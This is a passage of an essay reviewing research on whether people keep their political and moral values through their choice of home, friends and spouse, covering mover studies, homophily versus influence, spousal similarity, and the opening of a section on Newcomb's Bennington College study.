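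These people still chose to move. If someone takes a job in San Francisco and becomes more liberal in the same year for an unrelated reason, the change shows up in the equation as an effect of living in California. Party registration also isn't a value. People may register with the dominant local party just to vote in its primary, although the estimates fell only slightly when Cantoni and Pons looked only at moves between states with identical primary rules.

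Children have less say than adults in where they live. Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Childhood Environment on Political Behavior*, compared children who moved between the same two counties at different ages, and so spent different amounts of their childhood in each. Growing up where peers were 10 percentage points more likely to be Republicans made children 4.7 points more likely to become Republicans. Where they lived during adolescence had the most influence. Parents choose when to move, so the comparison assumes that families who moved when their children were younger did not differ in other relevant ways from those who moved when their children were older.

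A move caused by demolition is closer to one that nobody in the family chose. In *Moved to Vote*, Chyn and Haggag studied children who left disadvantaged neighbourhoods because the authorities demolished their public housing. As adults, they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to vote than children who had stayed, an increase of 12 per cent. This is a change in political participation and doesn't show which party or policies they favoured.

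The county result doesn't necessarily contradict the adoption studies, in which religious homes had little effect on how religious adoptees became. The two sets of findings concern different surroundings (counties and homes) and different outcomes (party registration and religiousness). A teenager's schoolmates may influence them even if their parents' churchgoing doesn't.

### Do people move house for political reasons?

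American states differ in their residents' age, race and income as well as their politics. People may move to live among others who share their politics, or they may move for work, housing or family and end up among them anyway, because people who want the same things from a place tend to vote alike.

Cantoni and Pons found no sign that movers' party affiliation was already shifting towards that of their new state before they left. If people commonly changed their politics and then moved to find like-minded neighbours, the shift should have started before the move. This doesn't rule out political migration by people whose views never changed, such as a lifelong Democrat who leaves Texas for a Democratic state. Moves from Republican to Democratic states were about as common as moves in the other direction, but Democrats could still have made most of the moves to Democratic states and Republicans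 most of the moves to Republican ones. The records don't include people's reasons for moving.

Bardi and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the Polish migrants' values already suited Britain. On arrival, however, the migrants were about as far from the British average as from the Polish one, roughly 1.6 standard deviations in each case. Britons cared much more than Poles about enjoying life, one of the biggest differences between the two countries, but the migrants hardly differed from other Poles on this. They stood out for wanting independence and novelty and for caring little about security and tradition, which are useful values for emigrating anywhere. Some may also have left to find work, since 19 per cent of them had been unemployed in Poland.

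This weakly favours the view that geographical sorting is mostly a by-product of other preferences. Sorting of this kind can still keep values stable. Someone who moves to a small town for a bigger garden, and finds churchgoing neighbours there, comes under the same influence as someone who moved to be near a church. If both later lose their faith, the second may leave, but the first still wants the garden and stays, and the neighbours keep drawing them back towards religion. In the model's terms, sorting by other preferences acts more like selection by fixed disposition than selection by current values.

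### Chosen and assigned settings side by side

The police trainees had chosen their setting and the college roommates hadn't, yet after less than a year most people in both groups had changed little. Slow learning explains the trainees' stability just as well as a good choice of career does. In the algebraic model, nine months in average surroundings closes about 8 per cent of the gap between a person and those surroundings, compared with 1.5 per cent in surroundings that are four-fifths matched. The police study was too small to detect that difference, because the smallest change it could detect was about half a standard deviation, which is many times larger.

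Research on movers and children shows that longer exposure has larger effects. Surroundings can therefore change people's values and politics, and the research on students shows that people also enter surroundings that already match their values. But none of these studies compares people who chose a setting with people who were forced into it. Military service comes closest, since some men volunteer and others are drafted, but the German study measured personality and the American ones measured political and racial attitudes.

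The evidence on whether these effects last is also mixed. The draft lottery's effects on politics mostly disappeared, while Brown and colleagues found that the effects of a childhood county decayed only slightly after a person's first election. PsyPost's *Cross-ethnic exposure in childhood predicts political behavior 70 years later* reports that people's childhood neighbours were still linked to their politics seven decades later, and this didn't seem to be because racially liberal white families chose to live near Black ones. Age may explain the difference, if adolescents absorb things that men in their twenties only react to. But many people also stay near where they grew up, among neighbours who go on influencing them, whereas nothing renewed the threat of the draft. The women of Bennington College, who kept the politics they acquired there for decades after leaving, are a better test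 of whether people can preserve a change through the company they choose.

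## Do friends agree because they chose each other or because they changed each other?

Whether people can protect their values by choosing their company depends on how much friends change each other. Similar people form ties more often than dissimilar people do, a pattern sociologists call homophily. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) distinguish status homophily (likeness in traits such as race, age, religion and education) from value homophily (likeness in attitudes and beliefs). They argue that value homophily often results from shared status. For example, people who meet through a church or a profession often share its politics.

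Some friends would be alike even if people chose their friends at random. At a college where 80 per cent of students are liberal and the rest conservative, 68 per cent of randomly paired friends would share the same politics (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). At an evenly divided college, half would. McPherson and colleagues call this chance similarity baseline homophily, and they call anything above it inbreeding homophily. If 80 per cent of pairs of friends at the mostly liberal college shared the same politics, 68 percentage points would be baseline homophily and 12 would be inbreeding homophily.

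Even those 12 points may not reflect a preference for political agreement. McPherson and colleagues warn that inbreeding homophily also includes the effects of clubs and workplaces that bring similar people together, and of other traits that correlate with political views. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network*, a study of a large university community, found that similar people were more likely to form ties, but that mutual friends and shared activities limited their choices.

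People become choosier when they have more choice. The psychologists Angela Bahns and Chris Crandall found that students at the large University of Kansas had friends more like themselves than students at small Kansas colleges did (described in Lynch, 2016, *Study finds our desire for 'like-minded others' is hard-wired*). So in the algebraic model of the value loop, the share of a person's surroundings that matches them (s) depends on who is available as well as on what the person wants.

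### Four students and two friendships

Suppose a survey in spring finds that Ana and Ben are friends and both conservative, while Cal and Dee are friends and both liberal. This could be chance, since four people can pair off in only three ways, and one of them puts the two conservatives together and the two liberals together. If it isn't chance, at least three different histories would produce the same result.

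| | Views in autumn | Why they became friends | What happened by spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Ana and Ben conservative, Cal and Dee liberal | They liked each other's politics | Nobody changed |
| Influence | Ana and Dee conservative, Ben and Cal liberal | They had neighbouring rooms | Ana persuaded Ben, and Cal persuaded Dee |
| A hidden trait | Ana and Dee conservative, Ben and Cal liberal | Ana and Ben grew up on farms, Cal and Dee in cities | Ben and Dee returned to the politics they grew up with |

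The spring survey can't show which of these happened. A later study by Bahns had the same problem. People who had friends with different politics thought better of the other side, but Bahns told PsyPost, in *Cross-party friendships are shockingly rare in the United States, study suggests*, that the data couldn't show whether the friendships or the goodwill came first.

Adding an autumn survey would show whether selection was the cause, because if it was, the friends would already have agreed in autumn. The survey would not separate influence from the hidden trait, because Ben and Dee move towards their friends' views in both cases. To tell those two apart, someone would have to ask where the students grew up.

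*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that this is a general problem. Ana's view in autumn is a clue to her upbringing and, because students with similar upbringings become friends, to Ben's as well. Ben's upbringing affects his view in spring, so Ana's earlier view helps to predict Ben's later one even if she never influences him. Taking account of Ben's earlier view doesn't solve this, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear. Researchers have to measure either the traits that affect people's views or the traits that affect their friendships.

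One proposed test for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ben names Ana as a friend but Ana doesn't name Ben, Ana should influence Ben more than he influences her, whereas a shared background should make each equally good at predicting the other. Shalizi and Thomas tried this test on 400 simulated people who had a hidden trait and no influence on each other. The named friend still appeared to have more influence in about 77 per cent of 5,000 runs, compared with about 50 per cent expected from an unbiased test. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends also share surroundings, so a strike on campus could shift Ana's and Ben's views in the same direction without either persuading the other.

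Influence between friends can also make people's choices appear to come from a fixed disposition. In another simulation by Shalizi and Thomas, people with the same fixed trait were more likely to be connected. Each person started with a random choice, then repeatedly copied someone they were connected to. The trait came to predict people's choices although it had no effect on them, and later in the same run the association reversed. A correlation between a lasting trait and people's politics is therefore weak evidence that their politics come from a fixed disposition.

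### Before, during and after a friendship

In a study published in 1978, the sociologist Denise Kandel asked high-school students to name their best friend and answer questions about marijuana use, misbehaviour, educational plans and politics, then asked them again at the end of the year. This let her compare pairs who stayed friends, pairs who split up and pairs who became friends during the year. Similarity between students before they became friends suggests selection, while growing similarity between lasting friends suggests influence.

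The textbook chapter *Homophily Measures* reports that friends who were similar in marijuana use, misbehaviour and educational plans tended to stay friends, while dissimilar friends tended to split up. New best friends were also more alike on these measures than the original pairs. Political leanings were weaker predictors of who would become friends or stop being friends.

Kandel's comparison cleanly separates choice from influence only if future friends haven't yet influenced each other, which is doubtful in a school where they may have sat together for years. It also assumes that no hidden trait or shared event makes lasting friends more alike.

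*The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily* (Jackson, Nei and colleagues, 2023) followed the 2013 intake at Caltech, a small university in California, for three years. Students named their five closest friends and completed tasks that measured traits such as altruism and willingness to take risks. Friends were somewhat alike in these changeable traits, but less so than in gender and ethnicity, and the similarity took longer to appear. It came almost entirely from students replacing old friends with more similar ones. Pairs who stayed friends from one year to the next rarely became more alike.

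Strangers can quickly sort themselves into friendships with people like them. In *Homophily in friendship choice during an early life transition*, Kempnich, Wölfer and colleagues followed two groups of new college students and found that, within one term, they had chosen friends who were similar to them on two-thirds of 16 traits. This similarity changed little afterwards, whereas steady influence would have kept making friends more alike.

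### Pairs who had a free choice

Bahns, Crandall and their colleagues looked for influence among 1,523 pairs of people, including friends, couples and acquaintances, whom they approached in public places. The pairs were more alike than chance on 86 per cent of the attitudes, values, personality traits and habits surveyed. Pairs who had known each other longer, or who discussed an issue more, did not agree more, as we would expect if friends changed each other. More intimate pairs were only slightly more alike, though pairs were reliably more alike on attitudes that mattered to both of them. Bahns and Crandall call this niche construction, meaning that people build a social world that already suits them.

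The 86 per cent figure shows how often likeness was detectable, not how strong it was. The likeness may be weak, at least for personality. A researcher on a different study told PsyPost that the correlations between friends' traits were only about 0.05 to 0.10 where they were significant at all.

The team also had students talk to strangers in large lecture classes. Overall, these pairs were no more alike than chance would predict, but the 23 per cent who interacted again after the first meeting were more alike than that. This is good evidence of selection, but it is imperfect because the students answered the attitude questions after they had met.

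It is harder to say whether these friends had no influence on each other or were already too similar to change each other. Bahns favours the second explanation and told Lynch that "there's little room for influence to occur" between people who start out similar. Friends who differ are a better test, and Lynch reports that their views didn't necessarily move closer over time. This is some evidence against the idea that friends keep values stable, because that idea depends on friends having some influence.

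### Political views in new networks

The findings for politics are different. *The Coevolution of Networks and Political Attitudes* (Lazer, Rubineau and colleagues, 2009) studied 164 students starting a master's degree in public policy. The students rated their politics from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative) in their first weeks, before they had much chance to influence each other. They reported who they socialized and studied with at the start of the second semester, and rated their politics again later that semester. Ninety students completed all three surveys.

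Shared politics had little to do with who became friends. Being in the same section, one of three groups the school had set up to take core classes together, mattered far more.

| What two students had in common | Social ties among pairs who shared it | Social ties among pairs who didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political view | 11.7% | 9.9% | 1.20 |
| Religion | 13.4% | 9.4% | 1.48 |
| Race | 14.8% | 7.1% | 2.28 |
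| Class section | 21.3% | 5.0% | 5.17 |

After Lazer and colleagues controlled for the other characteristics, political similarity had no significant effect on friendship. But friends' politics did predict how students' views changed. For each point more conservative a student's friends were on average at the start, the student's later view was about 0.6 to 0.8 points more conservative. A typical student who began at 3 would end at about 2.5 if their friends had initially averaged 2, and at about 3.4 if their friends had averaged 3. Study partners had no separate effect once the analysis included social ties.

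This effect is much larger than the one researchers found among randomly assigned roommates. Friends may influence students more than roommates do, but these students chose their friends, so a hidden trait could be responsible. Lazer and colleagues think this is implausible because students would have had to choose friends whose politics already leaned the way their own were about to move. But that is what happens to Ben and Dee in the hidden-trait example. One student said that his closest friends shared his interest in education policy, and such an interest could affect both friendships and politics.

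The weak political sorting is some evidence against this explanation. If a hidden trait both brought students together and strongly affected their politics, friends should have agreed from the start. But a trait whose effect was weak at first and grew during the year could still explain the result. An effect this large is also surprising because none of the students interviewed reported a major change in their politics.

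*Picking People or Pushing Politics*, a later study by the same group (Lazer, Rubineau and Neblo), followed people in a residential fellowship programme and again found that friends influenced each other's politics but had not chosen each other on that basis.

Stochastic actor-oriented models estimate selection and influence together. They simulate the time between surveys as a series of small decisions. In each one, a single person can add or drop a friendship, move one step along the political scale, or do nothing. Each option's score is a weighted sum of features, such as how similar the person would be to their friends. If one option scores d points more than another, it is e^d times as likely. The software adjusts the weights until the simulated friendships and opinions resemble the real ones. One weight then measures how much similarity affects friendships (selection), and another measures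 how much friends' views affect opinions (influence).

These models need panel data and strong assumptions about how people make decisions. Shalizi and Thomas point out that the models also assume researchers have measured everything that links friendship to opinion. A more elaborate model therefore doesn't remove the problem of hidden traits.

Wang, Lizardo and Hachen (2020), in *Neither influence nor selection*, applied such a model to 196 students who entered the University of Notre Dame in 2011 and 483 who entered in 2015. They followed both groups for four semesters, using phone calls and texts between participants as ties. Neither influence nor selection was statistically significant in either group.

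The estimates for selection are more precise than those for influence. Under the software's usual scaling, the published estimates imply that students with the same politics had 1.15 times the odds of a tie in the 2011 group, and 1.35 times in the 2015 group, compared with students at opposite ends of the scale. The 95 per cent intervals rule out odds ratios above about 1.9. For influence, the odds of moving a step towards one's friends' politics, rather than staying put, were 1.4 in the 2011 group (interval 0.8 to 2.6) and 1.9 in the 2015 group (0.7 to 5.2). These intervals are wide enough that the study could have missed a considerable influence.

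Party was a better predictor of change. In the 2015 group, Republicans were about 2.8 times as likely as Democrats to move a step in the conservative direction. This would make sense if students' answers fluctuated around a more settled identity. In the 2011 group, Romney voters were about 12 times as likely as Obama voters to move that way, but students reported their vote only in the last survey, after most of the change that the vote was supposed to predict.

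There is less evidence on moral attitudes. *Socio-Cognitive Processes and Peer-Network Influences in Defending and Bystanding* found that adolescents didn't choose friends who were similar to them in whether they stood up for victimised classmates. They tended to befriend classmates who differed from them in moral distress, roughly the discomfort of not doing what one thinks is right. Friends did seem to influence each other's behaviour and perceptions, but the researchers caution that friends in the same classroom also witness the same incidents.

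### Do like-minded friends slow change?

Most of the similarity between friends in personality, altruism and many everyday attitudes seems to come from people choosing similar friends and dropping dissimilar ones. None of these studies gives a percentage that would apply to values in general. Students' friendships show so little political sorting that there isn't much political agreement to explain.

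The value loop requires selection and influence to work together on the same values in the same people, and these studies don't find that. Bahns and Crandall's pairs and the Caltech students chose similar friends but showed little sign of changing each other. Lazer's policy students seemed to change each other, though they hadn't chosen their friends for their politics. If that influence was real, like-minded friends helped the policy students keep their views, but the students ended up with such friends mostly by chance.

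The Notre Dame students' politics were fairly stable even though their friends' politics were only slightly similar to their own. Between consecutive surveys, more than 90 per cent of students kept the same position or moved one step. Moran's I, a standard measure of similarity between connected people, was only about 0.1. That corresponds roughly to s = 0.1 in the algebraic model, so a person's distance from the average would halve in 7.3 years, only slightly longer than the 6.6 years without selection. Friendships sorted this weakly can't explain decades of stability.

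But two years is too short to show that friends make no difference. Someone who starts at 1 in the model would be at 0.83 after two years with s = 0.1 and at 0.96 with s = 0.8, a gap that is easy to miss when 40 to 50 per cent of students change their answer between surveys. The study also counted only ties between participants, all of whom had chosen the same Catholic university. Friends elsewhere may matter more to students who feel out of place. Two of the four conservatives whom Lazer and colleagues interviewed said the people closest to them were outside the school. Older adults have also had decades to lose touch with friends they disagree with. The scarcity of cross-party friendships in the United States suggests that older adults' friends are more like them politically than students' friends are, but none of these studies followed older adults to see whether such friends kept their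 values stable.

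## Do spouses start out alike or grow alike?

Couples talk about politics with each other more than with anyone else, as Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin note in *The Home as a Political Fortress*, and many do so for decades. If chosen company keeps adults' values stable, a spouse should matter more than a college friend. Spouses can keep each other's values stable in this way only if they agree when they pair up and keep influencing each other afterwards.

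Spouses agree, most of all on politics and religion. In 2011 John Alford and colleagues compared the spouses in more than 5,000 American couples, and PsyPost's *Spouses select partners political attitudes* describes the results. For *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes* (2026), Miculka and Imhoff surveyed two samples of 249 and 312 couples, mostly in Germany and Britain. The personality figures below come from 6,909 German couples whom Rammstedt and Schupp studied in 2008, as summarised in Replication Index's *Open SOEP spousal similarity in personality* (2020).

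| What spouses have in common | Correlation between spouses | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Churchgoing | Just over 0.7 | American |
| Political ideology | Above 0.6 | American |
| Left–right position | 0.49 and 0.66 | Two European samples |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.41 and 0.47 | Two European samples |
| Social dominance orientation | 0.33 and 0.57 | Two European samples |
| Values: caring for others versus getting ahead | 0.26 and 0.25 | Two European samples |
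| Values: openness to change versus tradition and security | 0.22 and 0.36 | Two European samples |
| Personality | 0.10 (extraversion) to 0.33 (openness) | German |
| Physical traits | 0.1 to 0.2 | American |

Spouses' similarity in values is much closer to their similarity in personality than to their similarity in politics. Noisier answers about values can't explain the gap with politics, because in the larger European sample, people's answers about values matched their own answers six months later almost as well as their answers about politics did. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between spouses to about 0.75 for left–right position, but only to 0.30 and 0.44 for the two value dimensions. Most of the research below concerns politics, religion or personality, so it probably overstates how alike spouses are in their values.

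### Four routes to a like-minded marriage

Suppose a devout woman has a devout husband. She may have wanted a man who shared her faith. She may have met him at church, where nearly everyone was devout, and married him for reasons unrelated to his faith. He may have become devout after the wedding. Or many couples who differed in faith may have separated, so that couples like this one make up a larger share of those still together.

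In the first two cases the spouses were alike from the start, which researchers call initial assortment. The third case is convergence. The fourth looks like convergence in a survey because people who have separated no longer count as couples.

In a hypothetical group of 100 couples, 60 agree about politics and 40 don't. Over some years, 10 per cent of the matched couples and 30 per cent of the mismatched ones separate, leaving 54 matched couples and 28 mismatched ones. The share of couples who agree has risen from 60 per cent to about 66 per cent (54 out of 82) without anyone changing their mind.

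In practice the effect seems to be smaller. In *Sleeping with the enemy*, Arpino and Di Nallo (2022) analysed surveys of 28,173 British couples between 1991 and 2021. After adjusting for differences in age, education, religion, ethnicity and occupation, they found that about 0.8 per cent of couples who supported the same party separated each year, compared with 1.1 per cent of couples who supported different parties. If those rates held for 20 years, agreement among the imaginary couples still together would rise only from 60 to 61 per cent.

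Disagreement over Brexit was more strongly linked to separation. Couples who disagreed about it before the 2016 referendum had 2.3 times the odds of separating over the next few years. But the odds were even higher, at more than three times, when only one partner gave a view, so quarrels about Europe can't fully explain the separations. Conservative–Labour couples were also no more likely to separate than Conservative–Liberal Democrat couples, even though their parties are further apart politically.

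Feng and Baker (1994), in *Spouse Similarity in Attitudes, Personality, and Psychological Well-Being*, checked for this effect another way, by looking back at couples who later divorced. They used Californian families surveyed in 1971–72, 1984–85 and 1988. At the first survey, spouses' political conservatism correlated at 0.66 among couples who stayed together and 0.57 among those who later divorced. The difference wasn't significant, but only 25 divorced couples had complete answers, so the true correlation for that group could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

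If disagreement breaks couples up, it should make them unhappy first. Miculka and Imhoff tested this with response surface analysis, which predicts a couple's satisfaction from both partners' scores and checks whether satisfaction is highest where the scores match. In their larger sample, this wasn't the case for any political attitude, either at the time or six months later. In the smaller sample, it was the case for authoritarianism, but only in the follow-up, which 76 couples completed. American couples may be more sensitive to political differences. Petrova (2025), in *New study finds political differences predict lower relationship quality*, reports modestly lower relationship quality among couples with differing politics.

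### After the wedding

Most studies that follow couples find no convergence in personality. Gonzaga, Carter and Buckwalter (2010) had measurements from before the partners met and from twice after they married. The future spouses were already alike, and the average couple didn't become more alike. Caspi and Herbener (1993), in *Marital assortment and phenotypic convergence*, reached the same conclusion from three older longitudinal studies.

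Mikhila Humbad and colleagues compared 1,296 Minnesota couples married for varying lengths of time, 19 years on average. Couples who had been married longer weren't more alike, except in aggression, according to MPR News' *Growing together maybe not* (2010). The sample had no recently married couples, so it would have missed any convergence in the early years. Among the German couples, those married longer were more alike, either because they had grown alike or because the mismatched couples had split up.

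The results for attitudes are similar, though the studies are weaker. A project in Iowa found that 291 newly married couples already agreed substantially, which suggests that their agreement didn't take years of marriage to develop. Miculka and Imhoff found no sign that the gap between partners' political attitudes was shrinking, but they followed one sample for only two months and the other for six. If spouses closed a tenth of the gap each year, they would close about 5 per cent of it in six months, which is too little to detect in a few hundred couples.

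Matthew Hammond and Chris Sibley followed 171 New Zealand couples every year from 2015 to 2018. Manis (2022), in *Couples' well-being and sociopolitical attitudes change independently over time*, reports that changes in one partner did little to predict changes in the other. Partners grew less alike in their satisfaction with the economy. However, Victoria University of Wellington's *New paper by Matt Hammond investigating personal relationships and wellbeing* mentions a few cases of short-term convergence in social and political views.

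Spouses who stay equally similar over a long marriage may still be influencing each other, because they would become less alike if their views changed independently. Suppose two people's views correlate at 0.6 when they marry, and each then changes independently at 2 per cent a year, the rough rate for Dutch adults' values. After 20 years the correlation should have fallen to about 0.27.

Caspi, Herbener and Ozer (1992) found that couples' personalities were as similar after 20 years as in the first year of marriage. They argued that shared experiences maintain a similarity that would otherwise fade. A couple who raise the same children and live among the same neighbours face many of the same pressures, even if neither persuades the other. Fixed dispositions could produce the same result, since two people with similar temperaments would stay alike even without shared experiences.

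Feng and Baker's couples grew less alike in conservatism but more alike in religiousness. Over about 17 years, among the pairs who answered all three surveys, the correlation between spouses fell from 0.51 to 0.36 for conservatism and rose from 0.53 to 0.69 for religiousness. Independent change at 2 per cent a year would have lowered the conservatism correlation to 0.26, but 88 couples are too few to distinguish that from 0.36.

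### Where spouses do seem to change each other

Feng and Baker dismissed that rise in religious similarity because marriage length had no consistent relation to similarity across their whole sample, and with 89 couples it could be chance. But Iyengar and colleagues, who surveyed 559 American couples in 2015, also found smaller religious differences among those married longer. The effect was small, and they found no significant one for party identification or lifestyle. Religion may stand out because couples tend to go to church together or not at all. It is also the area in which communities most often press their members to marry each other.

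Voting is another shared habit. *Assortative mating and turnout*, which draws on British panel surveys, found that people who begin a relationship with a voter become more likely to vote, though this doesn't show that their beliefs change.

The best recent evidence that partners influence each other's politics comes from a larger New Zealand dataset. Researchers tested whether a change in one partner's support for a party predicted a later change in the other's, as PsyPost's *Long term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support* explains. The original paper, *Intimate Partners' Political Influence* (2025), reports that women and men influenced each other's party support. Tracking these changes is a better test than checking whether the average couple grows more alike, because influence can stop partners' views from drifting apart without making them more similar.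 However, an outside event that affected one partner before the other could produce the same pattern.

Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, studied 118 traits in 51,664 British couples. They used genetic variants linked to each trait as a stand-in for it, because a spouse can't change the genes a person was born with. They found evidence of partner choice for 64 traits. For 40 of those, partners were more alike than the estimated effect of one partner's trait on the other's could explain, which suggests that something else, such as education or income, had also brought similar people together. The paper's title indicates that partners growing more alike contributed too.

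### American couples and their parties

Iyengar and colleagues found that 73 per cent of American couples shared a party identification in 1965 and 82 per cent in 2015, counting two independents as a match. The share who belonged to opposing parties or otherwise disagreed outright fell from 13 to 6 per cent. Voter registration records from 2014 showed almost the same level of agreement, 80.5 per cent of 18.6 million pairs, so the survey result wasn't peculiar to the people who answered.

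To find out when couples come to agree, Iyengar and colleagues looked for men and women of similar age who shared an address in 2016 but had lived apart in 2014. Of these couples, 64.7 per cent already matched in party in 2014, and 67.7 per cent matched in 2016. (Random pairing would give 33 per cent if Democrats, Republicans and independents were equally common.) Nearly all the agreement therefore came before they moved in together. But some must already have been dating in 2014, and the researchers acknowledge that a partner who is keen to marry might change sides during courtship.

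Agreement was higher among older couples, at 82.3 per cent where the younger spouse was at least 45 and 72.1 per cent where the younger spouse was 25 or under. At the British separation rates, 20 years of break-ups would account for only about one point of this ten-point difference. Iyengar and colleagues interpret the rest of the difference as a sign that persuasion is weak and selection is strong.

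Their own earlier figures suggest that older couples had changed more than this. In 1973, among people who had left high school in 1965 and since married, only 54.3 per cent of couples shared a party. By 2014, when that generation was in its late sixties, 82 per cent of couples over 45 did. Break-ups at the British rates would have raised the 1973 figure to only about 57 per cent in 40 years. The 1973 survey and the 2014 voter records measured party differently, and some people had remarried, so the gap measures change only roughly. But Laura Stoker and Kent Jennings used the panel that followed this generation until 1997 and found that spouses became more alike politically.

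Spouses may have come to agree more on party with little change in their values. In 1973, a conservative Southern couple could easily have included one Democrat and one Republican. As the parties sorted themselves by ideology, both spouses could have ended up Republican without changing their beliefs. Their party agreement would then reflect values they already shared when they married.

Today's couples seem to start out alike. Among recently married couples, agreement on party rose from 54.3 per cent in 1973 to 73.9 per cent in 2014, a much bigger increase than among couples in general. Iyengar and colleagues attribute this to polarization, which has made party matter more when people choose a spouse.

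### Wanting a match or just meeting one

Couples could still agree at the start merely because of where they live, worship and study. Iyengar and colleagues tested the effect of place by comparing postal districts. Nearly 80 per cent of couples agreed even in the most politically mixed districts, and the rate was only 5.7 percentage points higher in fairly uniform districts than in fairly mixed ones. This weakens the idea that people marry within their party because nobody else is available, but doesn't rule it out, since two people in a mixed district may still have met at an evangelical church or a trade union.

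Shared background seems to explain only a little more. It accounted for about 10 per cent of the political similarity in Alford's couples, according to PsyPost, and adjusting for age and education barely changed the correlations in Miculka and Imhoff's samples. Sjaarda and Kutalik attribute about 30 per cent of partners' similarity across many traits to household income, but partners who live together have the same household income, so some of that similarity could be a result of the relationship.

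Online dating lets researchers observe people as they choose partners. Gregory Huber and Neil Malhotra (2017) experimentally varied the politics on dating profiles and found that people preferred profiles that matched their own views. They also examined messages on a real dating site. Iyengar and colleagues report that shared ideology predicted whether two people would exchange messages somewhat better than shared party did, and that both were still predictive after Huber and Malhotra controlled for other similarities.

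Casey Klofstad and colleagues interpret dating data differently in *The Dating Preferences of Liberals and Conservatives*. They found that people look for partners like themselves in almost every respect, so political agreement could be a by-product of matching on other traits. Both accounts can be true if politics is one preference among many. Dating sites also show only the first step towards a marriage, and just 12 per cent of Americans who married between 2010 and 2015 had met on one.

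Which account is right matters for the stability of people's values, as it does when they choose where to live. Someone who wanted a quiet, orderly partner and ended up with one who was also conservative would probably choose the same sort of person again, even after their own politics had changed.

### Do like-minded spouses slow change?

In 1990, Avshalom Caspi and Ellen Herbener examined this question using personality data from married couples. Lavner and colleagues cite the study's average correlation of 0.50 between spouses' scores and their own earlier scores over eleven years. People who had married someone with a similar personality were more consistent than the others. Caspi and Herbener concluded that a similar spouse helps preserve a person's personality because daily life together keeps reinforcing existing dispositions.

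The value loop predicts this result, but other explanations could also account for it. Careless answering alone can link similarity to stability, because a man who rushes through the first questionnaire will look unlike his wife and also unlike himself eleven years later. A common mix of traits can create the same link, since people who have one resemble most possible spouses and, if they change at random within the usual range, will still resemble their earlier selves. Or people who are clear about what they want may both choose well-matched partners and change less, whomever they marry. A study would need several measurements from before the marriage to rule these explanations out.

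If partners change independently, as Hammond and Sibley's results suggest, a like-minded spouse isn't keeping anyone from changing. But three years is a short time, and the later New Zealand work on party support suggests that partners' changes are linked. On present evidence, spouses are more likely to slow changes in churchgoing, voting and party loyalty than changes in personality. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether they slow changes in values in Schwartz's sense.

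The algebraic model shows roughly how much a spouse could slow a person's drift toward the average. Suppose a spouse supplies a third of the social influence on a person, and the rest comes from average surroundings. With a learning rate of a = 0.1, a spouse who matches exactly and stays that way extends the half-life of the person's distance from the average from 6.6 years to about 10. A typical spouse, matched at 0.75 on politics, extends it to 8.9 years, and one matched at 0.3 on values extends it to 7.3. At that learning rate, marriage alone can't keep values stable for a lifetime, so friends, work and news would have to pull the same way.

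Spouses' influence on each other draws them closer together, but not necessarily towards where either began, so a wife who is converted may bring her husband with her. Sharing influences also gives a couple some protection from accidents that happen to only one of them. If two people fully share their influences and each meets separate accidents, their common position varies about 30 per cent less than either's would alone, because the accidents partly cancel out. Accidents that happen to both, such as a move abroad or the death of a child, don't cancel out. This influence could also preserve a change that came before the marriage, so it matters what sort of men the Bennington women married.

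## Why did the Bennington women keep their college politics for fifty years?

Most students who came to Bennington College, a new women's college in Vermont, in the 1930s shared their parents' Republican politics but gave them up while they were there. Nearly fifty years later, they were still far more liberal than other educated women their age. The social psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught them and studied them for the rest of his life, argued that they kept their new politics partly by choosing husbands and friends who shared them. If Newcomb was right, they chose people who fit the values they had acquired at college rather than the ones they grew up with.

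### Conservative students at a liberal college

Newcomb moved to Bennington in 1934 and found a student body that was "unrelievedly 'upper crust'", according to Converse's memoir *Theodore Mead Newcomb*. The teachers were mostly liberal, and the country was in the Depression. Newcomb saw this as a natural experiment in attitude change and began testing the same students year after year on a scale of political and economic progressivism.

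Newcomb also asked whom they preferred in the 1936 presidential election. The main candidates were the Republican Alf Landon and the Democratic president, Franklin Roosevelt. Norman Thomas ran as a Socialist and Earl Browder as a Communist. Newcomb's 1943 book, *Personality and Social Change*, gives the Bennington results by year of study. The last row shows the results of an October 1936 straw poll of 916 students at Vassar, an older women's college.

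| | Landon | Roosevelt | Thomas or Browder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennington, first year | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Bennington, second year | 43% | 43% | 15% |
| Bennington, third and fourth years | 15% | 54% | 30% |
| Vassar, all years | 60% | 28% | 11% |

Support for Landon varied much less among parents. It was 66 per cent among first-years' parents, 69 per cent among second-years' and 60 per cent among older students'.

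The first-years' preferences were close to those of their parents and of Vassar students, which suggests that Bennington did not simply attract young women who were already liberal. Their preferences were also typical of elite colleges, where Republicans were strong. *Landon Defeats Roosevelt* (2016) reports that in polls at 17 such colleges in 1932, the median share for the Republican, Herbert Hoover, was 63 per cent. Bennington's older students were the unusual ones. In a 1936 poll of 80,598 students in 34 states, reported in Vassar's entry for 17 October 1936, the Republican, Alf Landon, took 44 per cent. However, families that chose an experimental college may have had unusually independent daughters, who would have changed more easily wherever they went.

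The table compares different women, but Newcomb also tested the same women repeatedly and found that they moved left. Converse reports that they did so steadily over their college years. The gap in the table therefore isn't explained by the older students having been more liberal from the start. Newcomb also tested students at two nearby colleges, Williams and Skidmore, and found smaller differences between new students and seniors than at Bennington.

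*Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991), by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, covers the women's later lives. Seminar notes headed *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (2008) summarise its chapter on the college years. Women became more liberal as they went through Bennington, whichever year they entered. Newcomb considered and rejected the explanation that conservatives were dropping out. About 60 per cent of students from conservative families, presumably including some who had only just arrived, stayed Republican, while 90 per cent of those from liberal families stayed liberal. Careless answers would have produced similar amounts of switching in both directions, so the college seems to have made students more liberal.

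### Whose opinion mattered

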